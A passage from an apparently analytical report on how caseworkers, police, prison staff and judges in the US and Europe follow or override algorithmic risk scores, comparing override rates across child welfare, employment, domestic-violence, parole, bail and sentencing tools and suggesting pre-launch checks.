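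The overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45 percent after the tool's launch, probably because the county investigates about as many families as it has staff for. But the county investigated more families from the top of the risk scale and fewer from the low and middle parts. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared 11 screeners who had handled many referrals both before and after the launch and found no significant gain in consistency among them, though with so few screeners they could have detected only a very large gain.

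Screeners also kept their own view of each case. In the earlier study that the county cited, they rated every referral from 1 to 3 on both risk and the severity of the threat to the child, and multiplied the two ratings. Their decisions followed this product more closely than they followed the tool's score.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

The tool fetched its inputs from the county's databases when a screener requested a score. Some of these queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier referrals could be counted as having none. The displayed scores were usually right or nearly right, and when they were wrong they tended to be too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could open the records and find the correct history. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February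 2019.

To study the effects of the input errors, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores with corrected inputs. They compared the "shown score", which the screener had seen, with the "assessed score", which the screener should have seen. They grouped cases by shown score, then divided each group by whether that score was too low, correct or too high. If screeners had simply followed the shown score, the three subgroups within each group would have had the same screen-in rate. The data covered 27,575 child records from 11,802 referrals.

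When the score shown to staff was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of the cases whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Investigators never saw the score, and after their investigations the county accepted more than half of the underestimated cases in this range for services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

The pattern was weaker for scores that were too high. Across most of the score range, staff screened in overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones, and they were noticeably more sceptical only at the top. They screened in 66 percent of all flagged cases, but 57 percent of those flagged by mistake.

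Some of the families with mistaken flags needed an investigation because of what the caller had said, and staff would have closed some of the other cases without noticing anything odd about the score. The 43 percent figure therefore does not measure how often staff corrected mistaken flags rather than deferring to them.

The results for the children at highest risk are harder to explain. When the correct placement score was 18 or more, the screen-in rate was roughly the same whatever score the screener saw, even when the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low. Yet the screen-in rate for this group had risen by 13 percentage points when the tool was introduced. If seeing a high score caused that rise, seeing a much lower one should have reversed some of it. The tool's introduction may have led screeners to read the records more carefully in every case, or the flag may have had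 an effect too small to see in a simple comparison of rates. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found some support for the second explanation in 2022, when they reanalysed the fault with regression models in a new version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They detected a slight tendency towards automation bias in cases where closing the referral required a supervisor's approval.

The assessed score also has a weakness, because it was recalculated using later information about who was involved in the case. The people named on a referral can change as a case develops, for instance when staff identify a different perpetrator. An investigation can reveal such changes, so the decision to investigate may have raised some scores, which would make screeners look more perceptive than they were. The researchers thought these changes were unlikely to have affected scores as much as the false zeros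 did.

The fault provides good evidence against the idea that screeners deferred blindly to the score, at least in this office. They had the underlying records and time to read them, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers name access to records and earlier experience as likely reasons for the result, so an agency that gives new staff a score and no easy way to check it should not expect the same result.

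### Experience and reliance

Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether screeners' experience affected their decisions, using referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it, and as junior if they had started after the launch and handled at least 300. They compared the two groups' decisions on referrals for which the tool showed the same score, adjusting for the family's characteristics, the allegations, the month and the supervisor.

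Senior staff screened in far more referrals than junior staff did in similar cases. Junior staff's decisions also stayed closer to the score. They may have deferred to it, or those who had only worked with the tool may have learned to weigh a family's history much as the model does. Senior staff may have kept a habit of investigating when in doubt. It is impossible to tell which group decided better without knowing what happened to the families.

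The software fault allows a more direct test of whether junior staff deferred more to the scores. If they did, they should have been worse at compensating for wrong scores, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that they were. This is mildly reassuring, though the small number of screeners makes such a difference hard to detect.

The finding still matters for agencies with high staff turnover. As senior screeners leave, an office's decisions may move closer to the score even though nobody has chosen to give the score more weight. Cheng and Chouldechova therefore advise agencies to preserve the knowledge of staff who worked without the tool.

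### Racial gaps with workers and with the tool alone

The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also compares the county's actual decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The racial and socioeconomic gaps were substantially smaller in the actual decisions, and about the same size as before the tool's launch. Staff did not override the tool more readily for one group than for another.

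Fogliato and his co-authors present this as an argument for keeping people in the decision. The argument is reasonable, but a smaller gap does not show that staff recognised and corrected unfair scores. Suppose an algorithm alone would screen in 60 percent of Black children and 40 percent of white children. If staff follow it in half of all cases and screen in 45 percent of each group in the other half without looking at the score, the rates become 52.5 and 42.5 percent. The gap falls from 20 points to 10 without anyone identifying an unfair score. The researchers' explanation, that staff relied on factors other than the score, is consistent with both this effect and good judgment.

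Cheng and Chouldechova found that, at most score values, staff screened in Black and white children at different rates. The difference disappeared once they accounted for the characteristics of the cases and for the software fault, which had affected the two groups unequally. Families may still be treated unequally, because the adjustment removes any inequality in who gets reported and for what. Estimates of the tool's own effect on racial gaps also depend on the comparison used. Rittenhouse and colleagues used a different comparison and did find that the gaps narrowed.

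### The Allegheny tool today

These findings come from the tool's first years. Allegheny County DHS still describes the tool as in use but has since changed it. According to its April 2024 report, later versions predict only removal from home. The county dropped the re-referral score because a high value could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. With the low-risk protocol now in place, staff can also override the tool in either direction.

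According to that report, supervisors override the defaults "regularly", but it gives no current rate. The county also planned to tell screeners when their overrides had probably improved or worsened the tool's performance. This feedback would be useful because screeners who never learn how their overrides turned out have little chance to get better at them.

### What teams in Douglas County said about the score

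Eiermann and colleagues could study workers' reasons more directly because Douglas County agreed to film its teams' review meetings. The county filmed 52 meetings soon after introducing its tool, and the 41 surviving recordings cover 207 referrals.

A randomised trial gave only some teams access to the score. Some of these teams found no score for referrals that had arrived after 5 pm, because the software ran once a day at the close of business. Teams therefore saw a score for only some of the 207 referrals.

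Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral, including three on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and three on the initial discussion. They usually had a view by the time they opened the score, and their reaction depended on how the score compared with that view.

When the score matched the team's view, workers welcomed it and moved on. "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good," one caseworker said. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a matching score, although a model can be right for bad reasons or make the same mistake as the team.

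Teams dismissed mid-range scores as uninformative. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and said she did not know what it meant. The teams discussed only the score, although the screen also showed placement percentages that would have helped. Children with scores below 9, for example, had less than a 5 percent chance of placement.

Caseworkers discussed conflicting scores the most, but mostly to explain why the scores were off. They argued that the model gave too much weight to the past or to particular factors, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. Some of these explanations were sound. The model used nothing from the new report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured or that a parent had stopped taking medication. In four cases, teams closed a referral because the family already had a social worker or a parent had already been referred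 to a substance abuse counsellor.

Other explanations were wrong. One caseworker attributed a low score to a family history that contained only a single drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. Caseworkers could see those records and seem to have assumed that the model used them too. All of them had taken a three-hour training course, though some admitted that they had not read the materials. It is easy to produce a plausible explanation of what a model misses, but a team that does not know the model's inputs cannot tell whether the explanation is right.

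In the two cases where a score changed the decision, it was high and the team had planned to close the referral. In the first, which involved suspected physical abuse with unexplained cuts, a score of 16 led a caseworker to argue that the team should take its own uncertainty more seriously. In the second, a child with a score of 20 already had an open referral, and the team contacted the colleagues handling it to propose a joint investigation. In both cases the team already had some reason to worry. No low score persuaded a team to drop an investigation.

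Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more decisions to investigate and found no significant association (coefficient −0.02 per point, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). They take this as confirmation that scores rarely changed decisions. However, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval, about −0.10 to 0.06 per point, is compatible with odds of investigation at a score of 20 that are anywhere from about a sixth of the odds at a score of 1 to three times as high.

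The test also does not directly measure the score's influence, because a team that never saw the score would still produce an association if it judged risk much as the model did. The lack of an association therefore suggests mainly that teams were looking at other things, above all the new allegation. The transcripts are better evidence of influence, though the tool was new and caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The county has since updated the tool.

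Eiermann and colleagues found no sign of organised or principled resistance. Caseworkers followed the procedure, including when to open the score, and sometimes made a game of guessing it. One caseworker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15 and said she would "stick with 8". The teams consulted the tool after they had largely made up their minds, but they did not reject it, so "algorithm aversion" may be too strong a term.

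### Morning and afternoon sessions in a western county

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies similar teams in a large county in the western United States. Vaithianathan led the group that developed the Allegheny tool. From December 2021, because of a technical limitation, teams could see a risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. If the two sessions were otherwise alike, this would be close to a randomised experiment.

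Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score modestly reduced screening in for low-risk referrals, had no effect on higher-risk ones and lost influence over time. They also report that it moved some families from formal investigation to a less intrusive assessment. The finding that the effects were small seems more reliable than their exact pattern.

The full dataset has about 130,000 observations, one for each child on each referral between October 2020 and September 2023. But the researchers could reliably identify the session for only 12,243 of them, all from after the launch, and their main regressions use 6,845. They set out a difference-in-differences model to compare the gap between morning and afternoon before the launch with the gap afterwards, but later acknowledge that unreliable timestamps made this kind of comparison impossible.

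Ordinary differences between the sessions are hard to separate from the effect of the score. Morning teams, which had access to the score, screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was 11 in both sessions. The gap probably arose because the sessions handled somewhat different mixes of allegations and reporters, rather than because access to the score increased investigations.

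The main regressions also compare cases where teams used the optional score with cases where they did not. Teams used it for 4,424 of the 12,243 observations, and may have been more likely to open it for certain kinds of case. In the model with the most controls, using the score was associated with a screen-in rate about 9 percentage points lower for both low-risk and medium-risk referrals, with smaller differences for other risk groups. There was only weak evidence that these two groups differed from the lowest-risk group in this respect.

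An appendix compares referrals by whether the score was available rather than whether teams used it, which avoids the problem of teams choosing when to look. Low-risk referrals then no longer stand out, while the screen-in rate for high-risk referrals rises by about 8 percentage points relative to the lowest-risk group. The reported move towards less intrusive assessment is equally fragile. Without controls, use of the score was associated with a rate of formal investigation about 16 points lower for low-risk children and a rate of lighter assessment 2 points higher. With all the controls, the rate of formal investigation was only about 1 point lower, and the rate of lighter assessment was about 8 points lower.

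Teams opened the score more often over time, even as its apparent effect faded. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have learned from the score or stopped taking it seriously, or that its predictions may have become less accurate. Staff who had learned from the score should have kept making decisions closer to it even when they could not see it, while those who had stopped taking it seriously should have gradually returned to their old pattern.

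The software grouped scores into coloured risk categories, so two families with almost the same predicted risk could appear in different colours. Most of the boundaries between categories made no difference to decisions, but families just over the line from "high" (orange) to "very high" (red) were more likely to be investigated than those just below it. Some teams seem to have taken red to mean "investigate", though nobody had told them that it did.

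### Where the studies agree, and why their figures differ

Staff in all three counties used the score selectively and regularly relied on information it left out, especially the new allegation. High scores also seem to have influenced decisions more than middle ones. In Allegheny, investigations clearly rose among the highest-risk cases. In Douglas County, both decisions that changed followed high scores. In the western county, crossing into the red category was the only change of category that increased investigations.

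The tool's arrival made a larger difference in Allegheny than the score seems to have made in the other two counties. The override rule is one plausible reason, because rejecting a default takes more effort when it requires a supervisor's approval than disregarding a score that a team opens at the end of its discussion. But Allegheny also relied on individual screeners instead of teams and changed other procedures at about the same time, and no study varied the override rule alone.

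The published figures may look like competing estimates of how often staff override a tool, but they measure different things:

| Source | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County DHS | Flagged referrals that staff did not screen in, December 2016 to November 2018 | 39% |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | Flagged cases that staff did not screen in, August 2016 to December 2017 | 34% |
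| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | The same, where the flag was a mistake | 43% |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Decisions that teams changed after seeing the score | 2 decisions |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Difference in the screen-in rate for low-risk referrals when teams used the score, in the model with the most controls | about 9 points lower |

The Allegheny percentages measure how often screeners departed from a default, including when they never agreed with the flag and when they agreed at first but then learned something new. The Douglas County figure counts the times teams changed their minds. It should be divided by the number of cases in which a team saw a score that conflicted with its first view, but that number is unknown. The figure from the western county is a difference between groups of cases, so it does not identify any individual decision that the score changed.

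Researchers could not calculate an override rate like Allegheny's for Douglas County, even with perfect records, because the county's tool gave scores without a recommended or default decision. Suppose a team closed a referral with a score of 15. A researcher could count that as an override only after choosing the score at which to treat the tool as recommending an investigation, and a cutoff of 11 would give a very different rate from a cutoff of 18.

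## What officials do in job centres, courts, prisons and policing

Most tools in job centres, police forces and courts put a person in a category or attach a default decision to the result, which makes overrides easier to count than with Douglas County's tool. Override rates vary widely. Spanish police officers reportedly keep the computed risk level in about 95 percent of domestic violence cases, while the median judge in Kentucky departed from the default for about two thirds of the defendants it covered.

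### Job centres in Poland, Sweden and Austria

From 2014 to 2019, every public employment office in Poland had to profile the unemployed people who registered with it. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the values built into the tool, explains that profiling replaced an older system of broad target groups. A clerk interviewed the person at a computer and chose from fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options. The software gave each entry between 0 and 8 points and used the total to assign one of three profiles, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights.

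The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, 2 percent of the unemployed were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to profile III, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help.

Clerks changed only a very small share of the profiles. One likely reason, offered by HIIG, is that the rules made a profile difficult to change. Approval of the tool is a much less likely reason, because in the government's own evaluation, reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. These are shares of offices, not of clerks or cases, and an office could think a profile accurate but useless because it had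 little to offer the person. Even so, the rarity of changes is not good evidence that staff were content. Some clerks may also have chosen answers during the interview that led to the profile they wanted, which would not be recorded as an override.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, arguing mainly that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use. Profiling ended in June 2019. By then it had become a routine procedure, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*, and job-centre staff complained that it restricted the help they could give.

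Sweden's public employment service has used a statistical assessment tool since 2020, mainly to decide who should receive coaching from private companies. The tool sorts jobseekers into those who can look for work on their own, those who should get coaching and those who need more intensive support. Caseworkers see the recommended group but not the score behind it.

In 2022, caseworkers needed a committee's approval to give someone coaching when the recommendation was against it. They could withhold recommended coaching if they recorded a reason, though the agency strongly advised against withholding it. They were otherwise free to decide.

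Rambjer analysed 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made that year at the agency's central offices, counting both coaching and intensive support as "programmes". Caseworkers departed from the tool's recommendation in 13.5 percent of cases overall. The rate was 9.3 percent when the tool recommended searching alone and 53.7 percent when it recommended a programme.

The higher figure needs care because the agency kept no single record of the final decision. Rambjer counted most people as searching alone if they had not started a programme within three months. Someone the tool had recommended for intensive support could therefore count as a departure if they found a job before it began. Caseworkers recorded 3,161 reasons for departing from coaching recommendations, compared with roughly 6,500 departures from programme recommendations of all kinds. At least half of those departures therefore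 seem to have been inferred.

The recorded reasons also show that many caseworkers were not disputing the prediction. Rambjer reports five kinds of reason for letting someone search alone despite a coaching recommendation, covering 2,604 cases. In 1,164 of them, the jobseeker already had some work or was about to start a job. Another 448 were on the board of a company, and 295 were already getting help from an organisation funded by employers and unions. All three reasons make a jobseeker ineligible under the agency's guidelines, and together they account for 73 percent of the cases. Caseworkers contradicted the tool in only 502 cases, by citing a high chance of finding work. In the remaining 195, the jobseeker had declined the programme.

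Caseworkers could also correct a jobseeker's details and run the tool again. About 5 percent of the first profilings done in a meeting with a caseworker gave a different recommendation from the one made at registration. If the caseworker followed the new recommendation, the case counted as agreement, even though the caseworker had changed the result.

The agency introduced a new model in April 2023, partly because reviews had found weaknesses in the first one. Arbetsförmedlingen (2023), the agency's own report, says the new model ranks jobseekers better and accounts for how long they have been registered. Departures from the tool's recommendations remained common. Werket's *Månadsrapport* (2024), a trade newsletter, estimated that the tool placed about 268,000 people in the target group for coaching between May 2023 and April 2024, and that 55.8 percent of them never got a referral. Its estimate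 the previous December was 49.5 percent.

Werket attributes much of this to cuts in the coaching budget, which probably explain the increase better than a sudden change in caseworkers' judgment. The agency seems to have given some priority to people with the weakest job prospects. About 53 percent of people at their support level got a referral, compared with 37 percent at the middle level and 42 percent at the level for those with the strongest prospects. These figures are rough because Werket had to estimate the number of people from the number of profilings. But they show that an override rate can depend on how many places an agency can pay for. The tool was still in use in January 2026, when *Framåt genom rustande och matchande leverantörstjänster* (Andersson, Fernström and colleagues, 2026) described its recommendation as an aid to the caseworker's overall assessment.

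Austria has no override rate because its tool was never used nationally. The public employment service, AMS, announced in October 2018 that it would sort jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low prospects. It planned a nationwide launch for early 2021, but the data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers. But according to the court record in Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), it objected that the guidelines did not bind the agency and that some advisers might decide based on the profile alone.

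More than five years after the ban, a court ruled for AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* explains that the court found advisers kept full authority to decide and could use other information to override the algorithm. The ruling was of little practical use to AMS, which had to delete the project's data in 2020. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* describes the project as permanently dead. Although advisers were allowed to override the algorithm, the Polish experience is a reason not to assume that they would have done so often.

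### Domestic violence and parole in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. A formula gives most weight to the items that research has linked to repeat violence and produces a risk level. Each level comes with protection measures, from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

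Officers may raise the risk level if they see a greater danger. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study which found that they kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. The same figure appears in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, and in *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation republished by The Star. The government had released no comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit, so the later reports may well repeat the 2014 result, which would make the best-known override rate in European policing more than a decade old.

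Eticas concludes that VioGén is in practice "an automated system with minimal and inconsistent human oversight". The audit text in the AI Incident Database adds that officers raise the risk level even less often when they feel overworked. The auditors had to reverse-engineer the system and acknowledge that their sample of victims and lawyers was not representative. The 95 percent figure also does not fully support their conclusion, because some officers must have agreed with the level. The 5 percent figure counts only increases, so it leaves out officers who thought the level was too high.

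There is still good reason to worry that officers fail to raise some risk scores when they should. Only 35 percent of the women in the audit knew their score, and a woman who does not know that the system rated her low risk can hardly ask an officer to reconsider. Spain overhauled VioGén in January 2025. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), officers are trained to overrule the system when the evidence warrants it, so lack of formal permission does not explain why they seldom do.

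In Catalonia, prison staff have used RisCanvi for about 15 years to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, calls it the centrepiece of the process that leads to a request for parole. Professionals make the final assessment and can disagree with the algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that they agree with it in the great majority of cases, but gives no exact rate.

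Audits disagree about how far RisCanvi can be trusted. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* found it neither reliable nor fair enough, and reported that lawyers and psychologists who work with it often do not fully understand it. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a researcher who has worked on the tool, replied that Eticas had used data from 2015 and that RisCanvi had changed substantially since then. Dribia, an audit firm with access to official data for 2015 to 2020, found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality. But Euronews (2024) reports that Dribia also found that the algorithm failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. A psychologist who does not fully understand the tool might therefore miss a good reason to depart from a low rating for such a prisoner.

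An agreement rate for RisCanvi would also leave out prisoners with no current rating. Assessments expire after six months. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that, of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 79 percent had no valid assessment at the time. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025.

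### Bail in Kentucky and sentencing in Virginia

Before June 2011, judges in Kentucky could choose whether to consult a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. That month a state law, House Bill 463, made them consider it. The law also made release without a financial bond the default for defendants with low or moderate risk, though a judge could still require a bond if they gave a reason. Albright describes the change in the slides for *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a study of its effect on racial disparities.

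The law seemed to work at first. Research by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported by The Intercept (2020), found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By early 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

A research brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that before the law, 63 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants got out before trial. If judges had always followed the default of release without monetary bail, the figure would have risen to 100 percent. It rose by 4 points, about a ninth of the possible increase. The median judge followed the default for only 37 percent of these defendants. The overall release rate was higher because some defendants could pay bail.

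Judges were also more likely to reject the recommended release of a moderate-risk defendant if he was Black, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk assessment tools perpetuate inherent biases and prejudices*. (The article credits this 2019 study to Stevenson, but it is probably Albright's.) Judges seem to have treated "moderate" as reassuring for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. This pattern, which affected whether people went to jail, resembles the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found among members of the public in their second experiment.

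A statewide gap could also arise without any individual judge treating defendants unequally. If judges in mostly white counties followed the default more often than judges elsewhere, white defendants would benefit more from it. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, published in the student-edited Kentucky Law Journal, recommends regular training for judges, on the view that their overrides may introduce bias into a sound tool. Training on how to read the labels might help if judges interpret the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. It would do less about a difference between counties. For that, the state would first have to find out why some courts reject the default.

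Overrides can narrow a gap between groups as well as widen it. The Swedish tool recommended programmes for 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of people born in Sweden, but caseworkers' decisions brought the shares to 15.3 and 12.7 percent. Caseworkers overrode the tool in 18 percent of immigrants' cases and 12 percent of the others. Most of that difference arises because immigrants received more programme recommendations, which caseworkers often overrode for both groups. Overall, caseworkers overrode 53.7 percent of programme recommendations and 9.3 percent of the rest. If those rates had applied equally to both groups, caseworkers would still have overridden the tool in about 16 percent of immigrants' cases and 12 percent of the others. A raw difference in override rates is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment. The Kentucky finding is stronger evidence because it compares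 defendants with the same label.

Virginia gives judges a risk assessment when they sentence people for certain felonies. The assessment is advisory, which is the usual arrangement in American states according to *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan). *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges did respond to the assessments. An earlier version of the paper reports that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. Judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they were pursuing aims other than preventing reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, so the effect seems to have weakened, as in Kentucky.

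### The seven systems compared

| System | Output | Rule for departing | Measured rate | Period measured | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, jobseekers | One of three profiles | Clerks could change a profile, but the rules made it difficult | Very few profiles changed | Within 2014–2019 | Abolished in June 2019 |
| Sweden, jobseekers | Recommended group, without the score | A reason to withhold recommended coaching; committee approval to give coaching against the recommendation | 13.5% overall; 9.3% for "search alone", 53.7% for programmes | 2022 | In use in January 2026, with a newer model |
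| Austria, jobseekers | High, medium or low prospects | Advisers could override | None | Never in national use | Stopped in August 2020 and abandoned |
| VioGén, Spain | Risk level linked to protection measures | Officers may raise the level | Raised in about 5% of cases | 2014 study | In use; overhauled in January 2025 |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Estimated risk of reoffending | Professionals need not agree | Agreement in the "great majority" of cases | No dated figure | In use; update planned for 2025 |
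| Kentucky, bail | Risk category with release as the default for low and moderate risk | Judges had to give a reason | About two thirds for the median judge | After June 2011 | In use in 2020 |
| Virginia, sentencing | Risk assessment with a sentencing recommendation | Advisory, so judges could depart | Systematic departures, but no single rate | After adoption | In use in 2019 |

### Why the rates differ

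Eticas found that overworked officers raise the risk level less often, perhaps because they have less time to notice something the formula missed. However, a general shortage of time cannot explain the Swedish figures, because the same caseworkers departed from one recommendation almost six times as often as from the other. Some of that difference may come from longer meetings. The tool could recommend coaching only after several months of unemployment, and caseworkers usually had more time in follow-up meetings than in first ones.

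The idea that officials depart from a recommendation less often when doing so takes more work fits Poland, where the rules made changes difficult and clerks made few. It does not fit Kentucky, where judges had to give a reason and still rejected most defaults. Giving a reason takes little effort if nobody reads it, and Criminal Legal News reports that Kentucky had no oversight of how judges used or rejected the assessments. Having to persuade another person is probably a greater obstacle. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case, and staff there went against the flag much less often than Kentucky's judges rejected their default. The two groups differ in many other ways, so a better test would be to count how often Swedish caseworkers asked their committee for approval and how often they got it.

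Fear of blame is a popular explanation for how often officials override an algorithm, but it can account for either a high or a low rate unless we know who officials expect will blame them and for what. In bail cases, if a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the public may blame the judge, while few people hear about a harmless defendant who stayed in jail. The same reasoning predicts that Spanish officers would often raise a woman's risk level, the cautious choice, but they rarely do. Officers may feel safe from blame as long as they follow the official system, but judges in Kentucky could have used the default as cover in the same way, and most did not.

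In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to deal with competing pressures from the institutions around them. A judge who works this way may rely on a score when it supports a decision that could attract criticism and set it aside when it does not. Such a judge could follow the tool in many cases without deferring to it in any of them.

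Professional status separates Kentucky's judges, who are independent of the people who introduced the tool, from Polish clerks and Spanish police officers, who work under managers, but it explains the other cases less well. Swedish caseworkers have far less independence than judges, yet they departed from more than half of the programme recommendations. The psychologists and lawyers who use RisCanvi are professionally trained, but they mostly agree with its assessments.

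Kentucky shows that a default alone is not enough to make officials follow a tool, though a category or default might seem harder to reject than a bare score. It may matter more what happens if the official does nothing. A Polish profile took effect unless a clerk changed it, and a VioGén level stands unless an officer raises it. In Kentucky, the judge had to make a bail decision in every case, so following the default took about as much action as rejecting it. In Sweden, a jobseeker can search alone without any arrangements, while a programme requires a referral and a place. This explanation fits all four systems, but it was devised after the results were known, and four systems that differ in so many respects cannot confirm it. An agency could test it in a trial by keeping the tool and staff the same and randomly varying which outcome requires an extra step.

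### When a low override rate may reflect real agreement

In Sweden, the tool recommended that jobseekers search for work alone in about 91 percent of cases, and caseworkers chose this in 87.4 percent. Their decisions matched the tool's recommendations 86.5 percent of the time. Chance alone would have produced a match roughly 80 percent of the time, so it could account for most of the apparent compliance.

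Caseworkers overrode 53.7 percent of programme recommendations. By the same calculation, they would have overridden about 87 percent if they had ignored the tool and sent the same overall share of people to programmes. The actual rate was much lower either because the tool influenced them or because they noticed the same signs of difficulty. So programme recommendations may have influenced caseworkers the most, even though caseworkers often overrode them.

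Castillo Ocaranza reports that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts, so staff could plausibly agree with it often without being influenced by it. He also reports that it tends to be more lenient than the experts. If the staff who make decisions in Catalan prisons resemble those experts, they should sometimes want a higher risk rating than the tool gives. Very high agreement in practice would then suggest that the tool has made some of them more lenient.

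Dividing up VioGén's 95 percent in this way requires knowing how officers would have rated the same women on their own. If most of the women were at low risk and officers could see that, the figure might be mostly real agreement. Asking officers for their own rating first, in a sample of cases, would help to settle this and show how often they saw a greater danger but let VioGén's lower rating stand.

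## Fitting a tool to local conditions

Before any practitioner sees a score, an agency can check many of the conditions that affect how a tool is used. Under context, Nesta's guide advises getting the computers and networks in order, keeping the tool simple, investing in services as well as predictions, and expecting human bias to persist. The checks below include two that this list omits: whether the model's predictions hold locally, and which facts about a case never reach the model.

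| Condition | A check before launch |
|---|---|
| Local data and base rates | Score past local cases and compare the predictions with what happened, at each level of the score |
| Computers and connectivity | Have staff open the tool on their own equipment, in the places where they work |
| Workload and existing tools | Count the tools that staff already complete for one case, and decide which of them the new one replaces |
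| Services after a flag | Estimate how many people the tool will flag each month and compare that with the places available |
| Missing case facts | List what staff know when they decide, and mark which items the model receives |
| Human bias | Find out whether staff ever learn how their past cases turned out |

Connectivity is the easiest local condition to test. One practitioner Snow interviewed travelled between schools in rural England and often could not use the tool because the connection was poor. A test at head office would have missed this problem, and a manager who saw only the usage log might have mistaken the practitioner's low use for algorithm aversion.

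Practitioners also told Snow that they had "tool fatigue". The guide warns that staff are most likely to ignore the newest tool, especially if the agency adds it without withdrawing an older one.

To reduce bias, the guide recommends giving staff feedback on their decisions and time to reflect, and suggests drawing the feedback from the tool's own outcome records. But those records have an important gap. Munro (2019) points out in *Predictive analytics in child protection* that if a prediction leads an agency to remove a child, nobody finds out whether the child would have come to harm at home.

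### Services after a flag

The guide's item on services is based on two questions from Munro: "Do we have effective enough methods to deal with identified needs?" and "Do we have sufficient resources to provide the services?" She asks them about preventive screening, in which an agency looks for families likely to develop problems, after a question about the tool's accuracy. The guide applies the two questions to predictive tools in general, which seems reasonable because flagging a family doesn't help them unless something useful follows.

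A trial showing that a programme did better than the alternative is not enough to answer the first question. Munro also wants to know what share of people benefited, by how much, and whether the programme harmed anyone.

The answer to the second question depends on how many families the tool flags, including those it flags wrongly. In Munro's example, a tool detects 90 percent of abusive families and correctly clears 80 percent of the others. If 10 families in 100 are abusive, it flags 27, of which 9 are abusive and 18 are not. An agency that budgets for ten families will have far too few places for the 27 flagged. If 40 families in 100 are abusive, the same tool flags 48, of which 36 are abusive. A flag is correct one time in three in the first population and three times in four in the second.

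*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes what can happen when an agency skips this calculation. A tool at an American child-welfare agency referred children to a specialist team if it rated them at risk of sex trafficking. The team received a surge of cases and no extra resources, so the children who most needed its expertise got too little attention. Saxena and Guha note that this kind of harm is hard to measure. The tool might have looked successful in an evaluation that counted only how many at-risk children it found.

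### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

A model can rank people well in a new place and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose developers build a model in county A, where 30 percent of high-scoring children and 5 percent of low-scoring children enter foster care within two years. County B adopts the model unchanged. Each county has 1,000 referred children.

| Score | Children in each county | Predicted risk | Placed in county A | Placed in county B |
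|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 30% | 60 (30%) | 30 (15%) |
| Low | 800 | 5% | 40 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) |

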